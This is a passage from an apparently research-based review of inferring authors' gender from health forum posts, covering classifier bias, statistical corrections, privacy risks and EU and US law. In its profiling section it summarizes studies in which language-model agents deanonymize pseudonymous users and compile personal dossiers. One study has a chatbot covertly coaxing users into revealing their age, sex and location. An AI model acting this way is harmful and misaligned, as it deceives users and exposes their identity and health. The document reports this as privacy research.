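The last row assumes that these rates hold for all 186 participants. Depression was more common among women in this group, but counting the model's answers would make it appear slightly more common among men. With three examples and an instruction to treat everyone fairly, recall was 76 percent for both women and men, and the fairness score was a perfect 1.00. Among participants without depression, however, the model still gave false alarms for 38 percent of men and 22 percent of women, by the same calculation.

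The best evidence on gender comes from *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026). On TalkLife, a site where people share how they feel, users tag each post with a mood and can state their gender in their profile. The study used 1.7 million posts by 146,883 people who had chosen "female" or "male". It left out everyone else because their posts were too few for a statistical analysis.

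Researchers compared the mood tags people gave their own posts with the labels assigned by emotion dictionaries, fine-tuned transformers and nine language models. The dictionaries and transformers mistook negative posts for positive ones, or the reverse, significantly more often in men's posts in 115 of 144 combinations of model and mood, and never significantly more often in women's posts. All nine language models also did worse on men's posts, though the researchers tested only models they could run themselves, with at most 30 billion parameters.

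In a separate dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, human readers also did worse on men's writing, choosing the wrong emotion 27.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.6 percent for women's. Some of the gap may therefore come from what men write rather than from how the classifiers work. For example, if a man tags a post "lonely" but describes only what he had for dinner, readers can't identify the emotion from the text.

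Smirnov and colleagues calculated how far this gap could distort a comparison. Suppose equal shares of women and men feel lonely, and a classifier misses a share *e* of the lonely posts by women and *e* + Δ of those by men. Loneliness will then seem more common among women by a factor of 1 + *k*, where

*k* = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − Δ) − 1

If the classifier misses 30 percent of women's posts and 35 percent of men's, *k* is 0.70/0.65 − 1, or about 8 percent. In the study, *k* was above 10 percent for 48 percent of the combinations of model and mood. It averaged 15.5 percent for "lonely" and 3.8 percent for "annoyed".

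These figures compare an all-female group with an all-male one, and smaller differences in gender mix have much smaller effects. If the share of women on a forum rose from 50 to 60 percent, the average bias for "lonely" would make loneliness seem only about 1.4 percent more common. The bias is a serious concern for studies that compare women with men, or a breast cancer forum with a prostate cancer forum, but less so for studies that follow a single forum over time.

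### Can a fairness audit use inferred gender?

Most health forums don't record gender, so researchers auditing a classifier there may have to infer it. Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their inferred labels may have affected their results. Their gender classifier was 83.3 percent accurate, and they kept only people it classified with more than 95 percent confidence.

If errors in gender are random, they make a real gap look smaller. Let *a* be the accuracy of the gender labels. With equal numbers of women and men, and equal error rates for both,

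measured gap = true gap × (2*a* − 1)

If gender is inferred with 83.3 percent accuracy, a true gap of 20 percentage points between men and women in the depression classifier's recall would appear as about 13. Keeping only high-confidence predictions should raise the accuracy, but it also removes people like the Dutch boy, whose writing isn't typical of their gender. The audit then measures how well the depression classifier works for the people who remain, whose writing is typical.

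Gender-labeling errors that depend on writing style can make a depression classifier seem to work better for one gender when it works equally well for both. Suppose the classifier finds 80 percent of depressed people who write openly about their feelings and 50 percent of those who don't. If half the depressed women and half the depressed men write openly, it finds 65 percent of each. Now suppose the gender program mislabels a third of the women who don't write openly and a third of the men who do, but makes no other errors, so it is 83 percent accurate. Two thirds of the people it labels women write openly, compared with one third of those it labels men. An audit that relies on these labels would report that the classifier finds 70 percent of depressed women and 60 percent of depressed men, when it actually finds 65 percent of both.

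Aguirre and colleagues tried two other ways of labeling gender, and the depression classifiers performed similarly with all of them. In one, they split each person's tweets at random, then inferred gender from one half and detected depression from the other. This doesn't remove the problem in the example, because someone who writes openly in one half probably does so in the other. They also inferred gender from first names, which don't depend on writing style. That check is more reassuring, but they could do it only for part of CLPsych.

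A classifier can also be tested for gender bias without using the author's gender. In *Generalizable Natural Language Processing Framework for Migraine Reporting from Social Media*, Guo, Rajwal and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that recognizes posts by people who have migraines. To test it for bias, they changed gendered words in 5 percent of their test tweets, about 54. None of the classifications changed, and they took this to suggest that the model was not biased toward a specific gender.

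The test supports only the narrower conclusion that single gendered words hardly affect the classifier. In one of the Reddit examples, the author has a migraine and the gendered words refer to Asher, who has "soft toe beans" and is presumably a cat, so changing "he" to "she" doesn't change the author's gender. The test therefore doesn't show whether the classifier recognizes women's and men's own accounts of migraine equally well. To find that out, researchers need to know the gender of at least some authors, preferably from the authors themselves. An audit with inferred gender can still give them a reason to look more closely, as long as they don't treat a gap of a few points as established.

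### How wrong labels change a health finding

Researchers often use inferred gender to estimate what share of the people with a condition are women. Suppose the true share is *p*, and the program's recall is *w* for women and *m* for men. The program correctly labels a share *w* of the women and wrongly adds a share 1 − *m* of the men. The apparent share of women, *q*, is therefore

*q* = *pw* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

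GeM's recall on posts was 0.825 for women and 0.773 for men. If 90 percent of the patients in a group are women, the program would correctly label 0.9 × 0.825, or 74.25 percent of the group, as women. It would also mislabel some men as women, adding 0.1 × 0.227, or 2.27 percent of the group. The group would therefore appear to be about 77 percent women instead of 90 percent.

| True share of women | Apparent share of women |
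|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 77% |

The errors pull the estimated share of women in every group toward the middle. A condition that affects nine women for every man appears to affect only about three, and the difference between the first and last rows shrinks from 80 percentage points to 48. GeM gets the share right only when it is about 57 percent, because the number of women it misses then equals the number of men it wrongly counts as women.

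Misclassification also shrinks the measured differences between women and men. As an invented example, suppose a drug makes 20 percent of women and 10 percent of men dizzy, and 5,000 women and 5,000 men taking it post about the drug. GeM would label about 5,263 of them as women, of whom 1,137 would be men. Dizziness would appear to affect 17.8 percent of women and 11.8 percent of men, so women's risk would appear to be 1.5 times men's instead of twice. In a smaller study, the difference might no longer be statistically significant, and the researchers could miss a real drug-safety problem for women.

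If researchers know the program's recall, they can solve the equation for the true share:

*p* = (*q* + *m* − 1) / (*w* + *m* − 1)

For an apparent share of 76.5 percent, the corrected share is (0.765 + 0.773 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.773 − 1), or 90 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease counts from an imperfect test.

Dividing by 0.598 also magnifies any random error in the apparent share by about two thirds, and the magnification grows as the program becomes less accurate. If recall were 0.55 for both women and men, the researchers would divide by 0.10, magnifying the error tenfold. If it were 0.50 for both, the program's answers would contain no information about gender, so correction would be impossible.

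GeM's labels came from a program, so the corrected figure only estimates the share of women that the program's labels would give, which could still be far from the true share.

### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that recall is the same in the group under study as in the test that measured it. This assumption can easily fail when a program uses medical topics as clues to gender, as the models in Tsintsiper and colleagues' study did. An invented example with a milder version of the same habit shows what can happen:

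| | Arthritis forum | Heart disease forum |
|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 50% | 50% |
| Recall for women | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Recall for men | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Apparent share of women | 65% | 35% |
| Share after correction with average recall | 75% | 25% |

If the researchers tested the program on both forums together, they would find a recall of 0.80 for both women and men. Although these figures look balanced, using them in the formula moves both results further from the truth. The two forums have the same share of women, but after the correction one appears to have three times as many women as the other.

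To avoid this, the researchers would need a separate recall for each illness. Lokala and colleagues report GeM's recall for women and men only for all four mental health conditions combined, so a reader can't correct a comparison between, say, depression and PTSD.

An impossible result can reveal that the assumption has failed. If GeM labeled only 20 percent of a group as women, the formula would give a true share of minus 5 percent. GeM wrongly labels 22.7 percent of men as women, so it should label about that percentage as women even in a group with no women. A negative share means that the recall figures don't fit the group, or that the sample is very small. A possible result, such as the 75 percent in the table, doesn't show whether the recall figures fit.

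Posts about relatives cause a different failure, even if the program identifies every author's gender correctly. Suppose a researcher uses the author's gender as the patient's, a share *s* of the posts are about someone else, and women write 80 percent of those posts regardless of the patient's gender. The apparent share of women among the patients is then

*q* = (1 − *s*)*p* + 0.8*s*

In Karisani and Agichtein's tweets, *s* was about 8 percent for depression and 94 percent for Alzheimer's disease. The 80 percent is invented.

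| True share of women among patients | Apparent share, depression | Apparent share, Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 75% |
| 50% | 52% | 78% |
| 100% | 98% | 81% |

For depression, the apparent share of women is close to the true share. For Alzheimer's disease, it is between 75 and 81 percent no matter how many of the patients are women, because it mostly reflects the gender of the people who write about them. The researcher could in theory calculate the true share from the apparent one, but this requires dividing by 1 − *s*, or 0.06, so an error of 1 percentage point in the apparent share would become an error of about 17 points in the corrected one.

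The author's gender may also depend on the patient's, which the equation leaves out. If most posts about heart attacks on a forum come from wives asking about their husbands, most of the patients are men. A program that identified every author's gender correctly would still make most of the patients appear to be women.

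## Why is an inferred gender a privacy problem, and what does the law say?

An inferred gender rarely does much harm on its own. It becomes a privacy problem when someone combines it with other facts, because the combination can identify the author of an anonymous post or suggest that the author is pregnant. EU law protects health information much more strictly than gender, and the main US health privacy law doesn't cover public forums at all. Here is an invented post to try these ideas on:

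> I've been sick every morning for two weeks, and my doctor has taken me off my acne tablets. My sister had a miscarriage last month, so I don't want to worry her. Does ginger tea help?

The author writes under a pseudonym and doesn't mention their own gender or say that they might be pregnant.

### The post is public, and gender is no secret

There is a good argument that guessing this author's gender does not invade their privacy. They published the post for strangers to read, and any reader may wonder who wrote it. Most people also show their gender to everyone they meet, through their names, voices and clothes. If researchers may count public posts about nausea, it seems odd to stop them counting how many came from women.

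Many people seem to agree, at least in part. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. When prompted, all 18 said the chatbots inferred things about them, and 13 were comfortable with that. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people whether investigating someone's public information invades their privacy. The answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

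Participants in that survey were more worried about what investigators do with the information afterwards. They rated combining facts from several websites as significantly more invasive than inferring a fact from a single page.

That difference is the argument's main weakness. Suppose the author is a woman whose colleagues don't know that she has been sick every morning. Readers of the forum know about the sickness but not who she is. Her gender isn't a secret from either group, but it can help someone connect her to the posts.

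### Fewer people who could have written it

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that a zip code, birth date and gender are together enough to single out 87 percent of people in the United States. Staab and colleagues put the figure at half, which fits Sweeney's result when the town is known but the zip code is not.

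Gender narrows the search the least of the three, because it usually only halves the number of candidates. Suppose, using invented figures, that the author's earlier posts reveal that they are 34 and live in a town of 40,000 people. If one resident in 80 is that age, 500 people fit. If one in 100 of those takes acne tablets, five remain, and knowing the author's gender leaves two or three. Gender still matters at that point, because a neighbor or an employer might recognize one of the few people left.

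A less common gender narrows the search further. If a share *p* of a forum's users have the author's gender, learning it leaves a share *p* of the candidates. In bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates, the gain is

information = log₂(1 / *p*)

Singling out one person in the United States takes about 28 bits of information. On DailyStrength, the support site where about 83 percent of users were women, learning that an author is a woman provides about 0.3 bits, and learning that an author is a man provides about 2.6. A man in a mostly female support group therefore loses much more anonymity from a correct guess than a woman does.

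He is also easy to mislabel, and a searcher who trusted the wrong label would rule him out. A careful searcher would treat an inferred gender as a probability and keep some candidates of the other gender.

### What cheap profiling can do

In 2023, Staab and colleagues described how language models could make this kind of search routine. Someone collects everything a user has posted, has a model infer the user's attributes, and compares them with public records such as voter rolls. This could link a mental illness described under a pseudonym to a real name. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such risks, also describes inferring demographics from public posts as a step toward identifying who wrote them.

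The 2023 study tested only the inference step. The researchers themselves labeled 520 Reddit profiles, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. GPT-4 matched their labels 85.5 percent of the time across eight attributes. The match rate ranged from 62.5 percent for income to 97.8 percent for sex. A model working 240 times faster than the researchers would label the same profiles in about 28 minutes.

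GPT-4's 97.8 percent accuracy for sex means it was right about roughly 273 of 279 people. The study had 520 profiles, but the researchers scored the models only on labels they were at least "quite certain" about. For the other 241 people, they either recorded no sex or weren't confident in their answer, even though they had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The labels are also the researchers' conclusions rather than users' answers to a survey. The study is good evidence that a model can replace a patient human reader, but it doesn't show that a model can tell the sex of 97.8 percent of Reddit users.

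Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and location. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and 20 invented users, who had instructions not to reveal any of this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot identified the user's sex 67.9 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing, so the simulated users revealed fairly little about their sex.

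By 2026, researchers were testing the remaining steps with *agents*, programs in which a language model plans and carries out its own web searches. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each person's posts, removed names, links and account names but kept employers, interests and demographics, and had the agent try to identify the person. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

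According to the paper, these people were easier to identify than most because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages and so weren't trying to stay anonymous. When a separate system from the same study had to be right 99 percent of the time, it matched 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, but it linked only 2.8 percent of Reddit users across different film forums. Someone who opens a new account to ask one question about morning sickness is probably closer to the Reddit users.

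Chen and colleagues' agent does the opposite job. It starts with a person's full name and employer or university and collects everything it can find. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part:

| Searcher | Time per person | Facts found | Facts that were correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% | 3% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% | 30% |
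| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% | 3% |
| Human experts | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% | – |

According to the paper's summary, the agent is more than 90 percent accurate and takes less than 10 minutes, for under $3. In this test only GPT-4o was that fast and that accurate, and it refused nearly a third of the requests. The results of a second test were closer to those figures. Thirty volunteers from varied backgrounds checked the facts that the GPT-4.1 version had found about them. That version took six minutes per person, and 92 percent of the facts were right. From one volunteer's posts about cafes and restaurants, the agent worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth.

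Someone could use one kind of agent to link a pseudonym to a name, then the other to find that person's address, relatives and employer. Neither study tried this on a health forum, and errors in the first step would carry over into the second. But current models would probably do better than those Chen and colleagues tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, and cost is no longer much of an obstacle to anyone with a motive.

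### From a symptom to a pregnancy

The post about morning sickness has at least two explanations. Isotretinoin, a common acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, so doctors stop it if a patient becomes pregnant. It can also affect the liver, which is another reason to stop it and could explain the nausea. A reader who thinks the author is a man will think of the liver, while a reader who assumes a woman wrote it will probably think of pregnancy.

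Guessing an author's gender can also reveal information about their health. Suppose half the people who would write such a post are women, 60 percent of those women are pregnant, and none of the men are (all invented figures). Before a program guesses the author's gender, the probability that the author is pregnant is 30 percent. If the program is right 90 percent of the time for both women and men, a guess of "woman" raises that probability to 54 percent and a guess of "man" lowers it to 6 percent.

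An inferred gender can point to other private facts. If someone's older posts read as a woman's and their recent ones ask about testosterone injections, together they suggest a gender transition. If a program labels an author "woman" and the author asks about missed periods one month and traveling to a clinic in another state the next, a reader may suspect an abortion.

People often state these things outright, so no inference is needed. One person interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues gave a chatbot their hormone test results and asked what they meant. Another described symptoms during an abortion at home and asked how much bleeding should cause concern. Gender inference adds risk mainly for people who disclose less, such as the author who mentioned only sickness and acne tablets.

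### A wrong guess can hurt too

An inaccurate program can still harm people. If a man with a liver problem wrote the post, a program that labels him a woman could show him advertisements for prenatal vitamins. Most people wouldn't mind that, but it would be more serious for a woman whose controlling partner sees the same advertisements and concludes that she is hiding a pregnancy.

The inferred gender can also be wrong when the health inference is right. A pregnant transgender man could receive advertisements that address him as a woman and reveal his pregnancy to anyone who sees his screen. The survey of Twitter users suggested that misgendering is common enough to matter here.

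Six of the 18 people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed were uneasy about mistaken inferences. One imagined reading about abortion out of curiosity, later becoming pregnant and miscarrying, and then being told that the miscarriage must have been an abortion. In a state that bans abortion, that wrong inference would be more dangerous for this person than a correct one.

### Relatives who never posted

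The example post reveals more about the sister than about its author. It discloses her gender, her miscarriage and roughly when it happened. She may not know that the post exists, and she can't delete it. She is anonymous as long as the author is, but anyone who identifies the author can usually find the sister easily.

The search can also start with the relative. When preparing their profiles, Lermen and colleagues left in the names of people connected to each user because they considered these too broad to identify the user on their own. But a sister's first name could be a useful clue when combined with a town and an occupation.

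Confusion between people creates another risk. One interview participant, who lived in a state that bans abortion, asked a chatbot for nearby abortion clinics on behalf of a friend and gave their own location. Anyone reading that conversation later might reasonably conclude that the participant was looking for an abortion. Another participant shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. The participant found this funny, but other couples might not.

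### Has anyone been harmed?

The profiling studies test what software can do and the interviews record people's fears, but neither documents a case of someone losing a job, being prosecuted or being stalked because a program inferred their gender from a health post. One interview participant said that no case had yet shown how a chatbot company would respond if the government demanded such conversations.

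Fear of what a company might infer can harm people even if the inference never happens, because it can keep them from getting useful health information. Six of the nine participants living in states that ban abortion told Kaleva and colleagues that they avoided asking chatbots about abortion because of the legal risk. One woman wanted to ask about miscarriage but didn't, because she didn't want to share that. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common this is.

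In 2022, police in Nebraska used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills. Prosecutors used the messages in their case against the mother, who later went to prison. The case shows how serious exposure can be, but it didn't depend on gender inference, because the police knew who they were investigating and could read about the pills in the messages.

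Chen and colleagues describe a case closer to profiling, in which AI search tools assembled scattered public information about students. A social media post about the case drew 2,159 comments, many of them from people who felt helpless, and the reported harms included targeted harassment and distress. The researchers used a language model to help sort the comments and don't say they checked the individual stories. The tools also started from students' names, not from anonymous health posts.

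Harm from an inferred gender would be hard to document. Someone who doesn't get a job interview usually won't learn that the employer found an old post about morning sickness. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is small. I still think exposing the health condition is much more serious than exposing gender, and EU law also protects health data more strictly.

### Gender and health under the GDPR

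The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Posts written under a pseudonym are still protected if someone could identify the author using means that are reasonably likely to be used. People are more likely to use an agent that costs $4 than to hire a private detective, so the new studies strengthen the case that old forum posts are personal data. No court seems to have ruled on that argument yet. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, so it may not stop someone from running such a search on a former partner.

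Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include health, sex life and sexual orientation. Gender isn't on the list, so a company needs an ordinary legal ground to process it, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Processing health data is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

An inferred gender is hard to separate from health data when it comes from a health post. If a company stores the label "woman" with a post about morning sickness, it is storing health data about a woman. The label counts as ordinary data only if the company separates it from the post, for example by copying it into an advertising profile.

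Case C-184/20, from 2022, shows how ordinary data can become sensitive. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests and planned to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether publishing that name counted as processing data about sexual orientation, since a reader could deduce the person's orientation from it.

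The CJEU has ruled that data disclosing someone's sexual orientation indirectly, through "comparison or deduction", are special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. The wording had left this unclear. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could mean that only a direct statement counts. The court rejected that reading because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would weaken the high level of protection the law is meant to provide.

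Gender is the middle step in that deduction. *What is in a name?*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that a first name in most cultures suggests a gender, and that the genders of two spouses suggest their sexual orientation. A health post that mentions "my husband" already gives the partner's gender, so a program that infers the author's gender can also infer their likely sexual orientation.

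The table applies this reasoning to labels that a company might attach to an author who can be identified:

| What the company stores | Is it special category data? |
|---|---|
| "Woman", and nothing else | No |
| "Woman", together with the post about sickness | Yes, because the post concerns health |
| "Probably pregnant" | Almost certainly, even though it is a guess |
| "Man" and "has a husband" | Probably, by the reasoning in C-184/20 |
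| "Woman", guessed only from "my husband" | No court seems to have decided |

A court could plausibly decide the case in the last row either way. The program can get from "my husband" to "woman" only by assuming that the author is attracted to men and isn't a man, so the gender the company stores depends on a guess about sexual orientation.

In a 2023 case about Facebook, C-252/21, the CJEU held that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a wrong guess isn't exempt. The protection also applies when it is uncertain whose health is involved. Fratini (2024) describes a German case, Lindenapotheke, about online orders for medicines that need no prescription. The German court had doubted that such orders were health data, because customers may be buying for someone else who can't be identified. The CJEU ruled that they are, even if it is only probable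 that the medicine is for the customer. A health post that might be about the author or a relative raises much the same doubt, so a company would be unwise to rely on it to argue that Article 9 doesn't apply.

### Does it matter that the author made the post public?

Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. The person who wrote the example post has clearly made the sickness and the acne tablets public, but not a pregnancy, which a company could only infer.

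A 2024 case, C-446/21, suggests that the Court reads this exception narrowly. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public event that he was gay. The Court held that this didn't allow Facebook's owner to collect other data about his sexual orientation from outside the platform and use it for targeted advertising. Inferring a new fact from the public statement itself is slightly different, and no court seems to have decided whether the exception covers it. Even where the exception applies, a company still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data.

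The exception does not cover data about the sister, because it applies only to data that people publish about themselves, and she has published nothing. If someone can identify her, a company that stores the post is storing health data about her without her consent.

The poster could also be responsible. In Lindqvist (2003), the Court ruled that a Swedish church volunteer had published health data when she mentioned on a public website that a colleague had hurt her foot and was on partial medical leave. It also ruled that publishing this to the whole internet wasn't a purely personal activity. By that reasoning, someone who posts about an identifiable sister's miscarriage may be breaking the same law that protects the poster. Regulators are unlikely to pursue people who ask strangers for help, but the ruling shows that the relatives they write about have rights too.

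In C-184/20, the CJEU reached a similar conclusion about people whose information is disclosed by someone else. It noted that the declarations exposed partners and relatives who held no public office, so the reasons for scrutinizing officials didn't apply to them in the same way. It suggested replacing a partner's name with a generic term such as "spouse" or "partner". It also warned that combining published details could build a particularly detailed picture of people's private lives.

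Health researchers have more freedom to use health data than advertisers do, because the GDPR allows national or EU law to permit its use for scientific research with suitable safeguards. They still have to limit the data to what they need. A study of nausea remedies might have no reason to record the author's gender, let alone the sister's.

### Asking for a title, and correcting a mistake

A company can break the GDPR by asking for a gender it doesn't need. In C-394/23, a French association called Mousse challenged the railway company SNCF Connect for making customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the company wanted titles to personalize its messages. The Court found that this wasn't indispensable for selling train tickets, because the company could greet everyone neutrally.

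The company could still argue that it had a legitimate interest in personalizing its messages. According to the CJEU, that argument fails if the company didn't tell customers about the interest when it collected their titles, if it goes beyond what is strictly necessary, or if the customers' rights outweigh its interest. The risk of discrimination based on gender identity can be enough for their rights to outweigh it.

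If a company may not demand a customer's title to write "Dear Madam", it will struggle to justify secretly guessing one for the same purpose. The person who posted about sickness would not see the guess being made, whereas a customer can see the question on a form. But the judgment is about a compulsory question, and no court seems to have applied it to an inferred gender. Drug-safety researchers also have a better reason to know a patient's gender than a railway has to know a customer's.

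If a company stores the wrong gender for someone, that person may be able to have it corrected. The Deldits case (C-247/23) concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary granted the person refugee status in 2014 on the basis of their transgender identity, supported by medical certificates. Officials then registered the person as female, although their gender identity was male.

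The CJEU's official notice of the ruling, *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), bases it on the GDPR's requirement that data be accurate and its right to have errors corrected. A country may ask for reasonable evidence but may not require proof of surgery. The campaign group TGEU stresses another part of the judgment, which is that a record meant to identify a person should show the gender that the person lives in, not the one assigned at birth.

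Hungary's supreme court has since read this narrowly. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, reports that a woman asked for a correction to a register that recorded "sex". She argued that the entry should match her lived gender because the register didn't specify "sex at birth". The court rejected her claim. Whether an entry is accurate therefore depends on whether the register is supposed to record sex or gender.

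Suppose a company's advertising profile labels the author of the example post a woman, and he is a man. He could ask for a correction under the same rules as the refugee, but he would first have to discover the label and show that the pseudonymous account is his. The company might reply that the label is only a prediction of which advertisements he will click on, not a statement of his gender, and that the prediction is accurate. I don't find this convincing if the field is called "gender", but no court seems to have decided the question.

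A newer ruling won't help him. Agence Europe's *EU country must allow citizen who has exercised right to free movement* covers C-43/24, a March 2026 ruling on a Bulgarian woman who had moved to Italy and asked Bulgaria to change the gender in her records. The Court ruled in her favor based on EU citizens' right to live in other member states, which binds governments but not an advertiser who has misread a post.

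### The AI Act and proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU's AI Act regulates *biometric categorization*, which means sorting people into groups by their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. The Act bans systems that use such data to deduce a few listed traits, including race, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but gender isn't on the list.

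The words of a health post are probably not biometric data. In its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the European Commission distinguishes between inferring emotions from what people write, which doesn't use biometric data, and inferring them from how people type, which does. The same definition of biometric data applies to inferring gender. A program that guesses the author's gender from "my husband" would fall outside the rules, while one that guesses it from a voice message would use biometric data. Writing style is less clear, because one could call it a behavioral characteristic. No court seems to have decided whether the rules cover a program that relies on style alone.

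In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would make the definition of personal data depend more explicitly on who holds the data. Information wouldn't be personal for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person it describes. A forum archive could then be personal data for a company that runs profiling agents but not for a small research group that doesn't. Another change would make it easier, under certain conditions, to develop AI systems using training data that includes some special category data.

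An earlier leaked draft went further and would have limited most of the extra protection to data that directly reveal someone's health or sexual orientation, undoing much of C-184/20. An inference such as "probably pregnant", drawn from a post about sickness, might then have lost its special status. The Commission left this limit out of its formal proposal. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree to it, and all the judgments described here interpret the GDPR without the proposed changes.

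### The United States: HIPAA and Washington's health data law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, certain companies that process medical claims, and contractors that handle data for any of these. It doesn't protect all health information, though many Americans assume it does. If the person who wrote the example post told a doctor about the sickness, HIPAA would protect the doctor's notes, but it doesn't protect the forum post or stop a company from inferring a pregnancy from it.

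Some of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed understood this. One said that ChatGPT isn't bound by HIPAA and that users should assume anyone can use their data. Most of the 18 were unaware of the privacy rules for chatbots or had little confidence in them. Kaleva and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which people who used chatbots for mental health support often assumed, wrongly, that HIPAA applied.

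HIPAA treats gender as fairly harmless, even in medical records. A hospital can leave gender in records it releases as "de-identified" if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, at least the last two digits of the zip code and every part of a date except the year. This makes sense given Sweeney's finding, because gender identifies few people once the exact birth date and full zip code are gone. Forum posts aren't de-identified this way, so a program may still find gender, birth date and zip code in them.

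Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to cover some of what HIPAA leaves out. The Act applies to companies that do business in Washington or aim their products at people there, and it requires consent for most collection of health data beyond what a service needs. Two of its definitions are unusually well suited to inference. It defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", and it counts as health data the information that a company derives from non-health data to link a person with a health condition, including through "algorithms or machine learning".

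Suppose the author lives in Spokane, and a shop infers a pregnancy from purchases of ginger tea and unscented soap. Under the Act, the inferred pregnancy is health data, even though the list of purchases is not. An inferred gender alone probably isn't health data, because it doesn't show anything about the person's health, but it could become health data if the shop used it to work out who is pregnant.

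It is less clear whether the Act protects the post itself, because it excludes "publicly available information", which covers material in widely distributed media that a company reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. A post on an open forum may well qualify, but one in a private support group probably doesn't. A company could argue that anything it infers from an open post is therefore unprotected. The person who wrote the post could reply that they made a stomach complaint public, not a pregnancy. European law leaves the same question open, and no court seems to have settled it in Washington either.

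If the sister also lives in Washington and the company can identify her, she has a stronger claim than the author because she told only her family about her miscarriage. Both individuals and the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, but she would first have to find out that the post exists and that a company has used it.

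## What reduces the errors and the exposure?

Researchers can reduce errors by recording the author's and the patient's gender separately and writing "unknown" when the evidence is weak. People who post can reduce their exposure by rewording the clues to their gender, and language models do this better than most people. These aims conflict, because the words that help a researcher label a patient correctly are the ones a cautious patient would remove. A doctor may need those words too. Here is an invented post to try both on:

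> I've had palpitations ever since I got my IUD in March. My grandad had them too before his heart attack, but he never told a doctor. My husband thinks it's stress. Should I have the coil taken out?

### A record for each person

A program that returns one label for this post has to choose between the author and the grandfather. A record with a row for each of them avoids that choice:

| Person | Role | Gender | Evidence | Certainty | Health details |
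|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person posting | author and subject | woman | "my IUD", "My husband" | 4 | palpitations, IUD |
| The grandfather | subject | man | "grandad", "his", "he" | 5 | palpitations, heart attack |

The author always gets a row, even if the post is about someone else. In the earlier example of a sister made dizzy by new tablets, the author's gender would be "unknown" and the sister's would be "woman". The husband in the IUD post has no row because his gender is irrelevant to a study of palpitations.

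The certainty scores follow a prompt in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which defines 1 as a subjective guess, 4 as an inference from indirect clues and 5 as clear evidence in the text. The author above gets a 4 because some transgender men have IUDs and some men have husbands. Another prompt from the same team makes the model quote the exact words behind each step of an inference. The team wrote these prompts to find out what an attacker could learn about an author, but researchers can use the same rules to build a record.

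A simple program can catch invented evidence by checking that the quoted words appear in the post. It can't check whose IUD it is, so a person still needs to read a sample. Telling the model it may answer "unknown" also helps, as the second prompt in the DAIQ study showed, while changing a model's internal activity worked less well. Nobody seems to have measured how much separate records improve accuracy on posts that switch between people.

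### A stricter threshold

Researchers can use only the labels that reach a minimum certainty. Suppose a model scores 1,000 authors with these results (all invented):

| Minimum certainty | Authors labeled | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 721 | 279 | 72% |
| 3 | 550 | 473 | 77 | 86% |
| 4 | 350 | 323 | 27 | 92% |
| 5 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 98% |

Raising the minimum from 4 to 5 removes 25 of the 27 errors, but it also removes 225 correct labels. That loss is acceptable in a study with a million posts, which would have enough data even without most of them, but not in a study of a rare disease, where there are few posts to begin with.

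The trade works only if answers with higher confidence scores are more accurate. In Lee's test with exam answers, most models were no more accurate when they were more confident. It is safer to tie each score to a kind of evidence, such as a self-description or a mention of a partner, and check each kind against posts whose authors have stated their gender.

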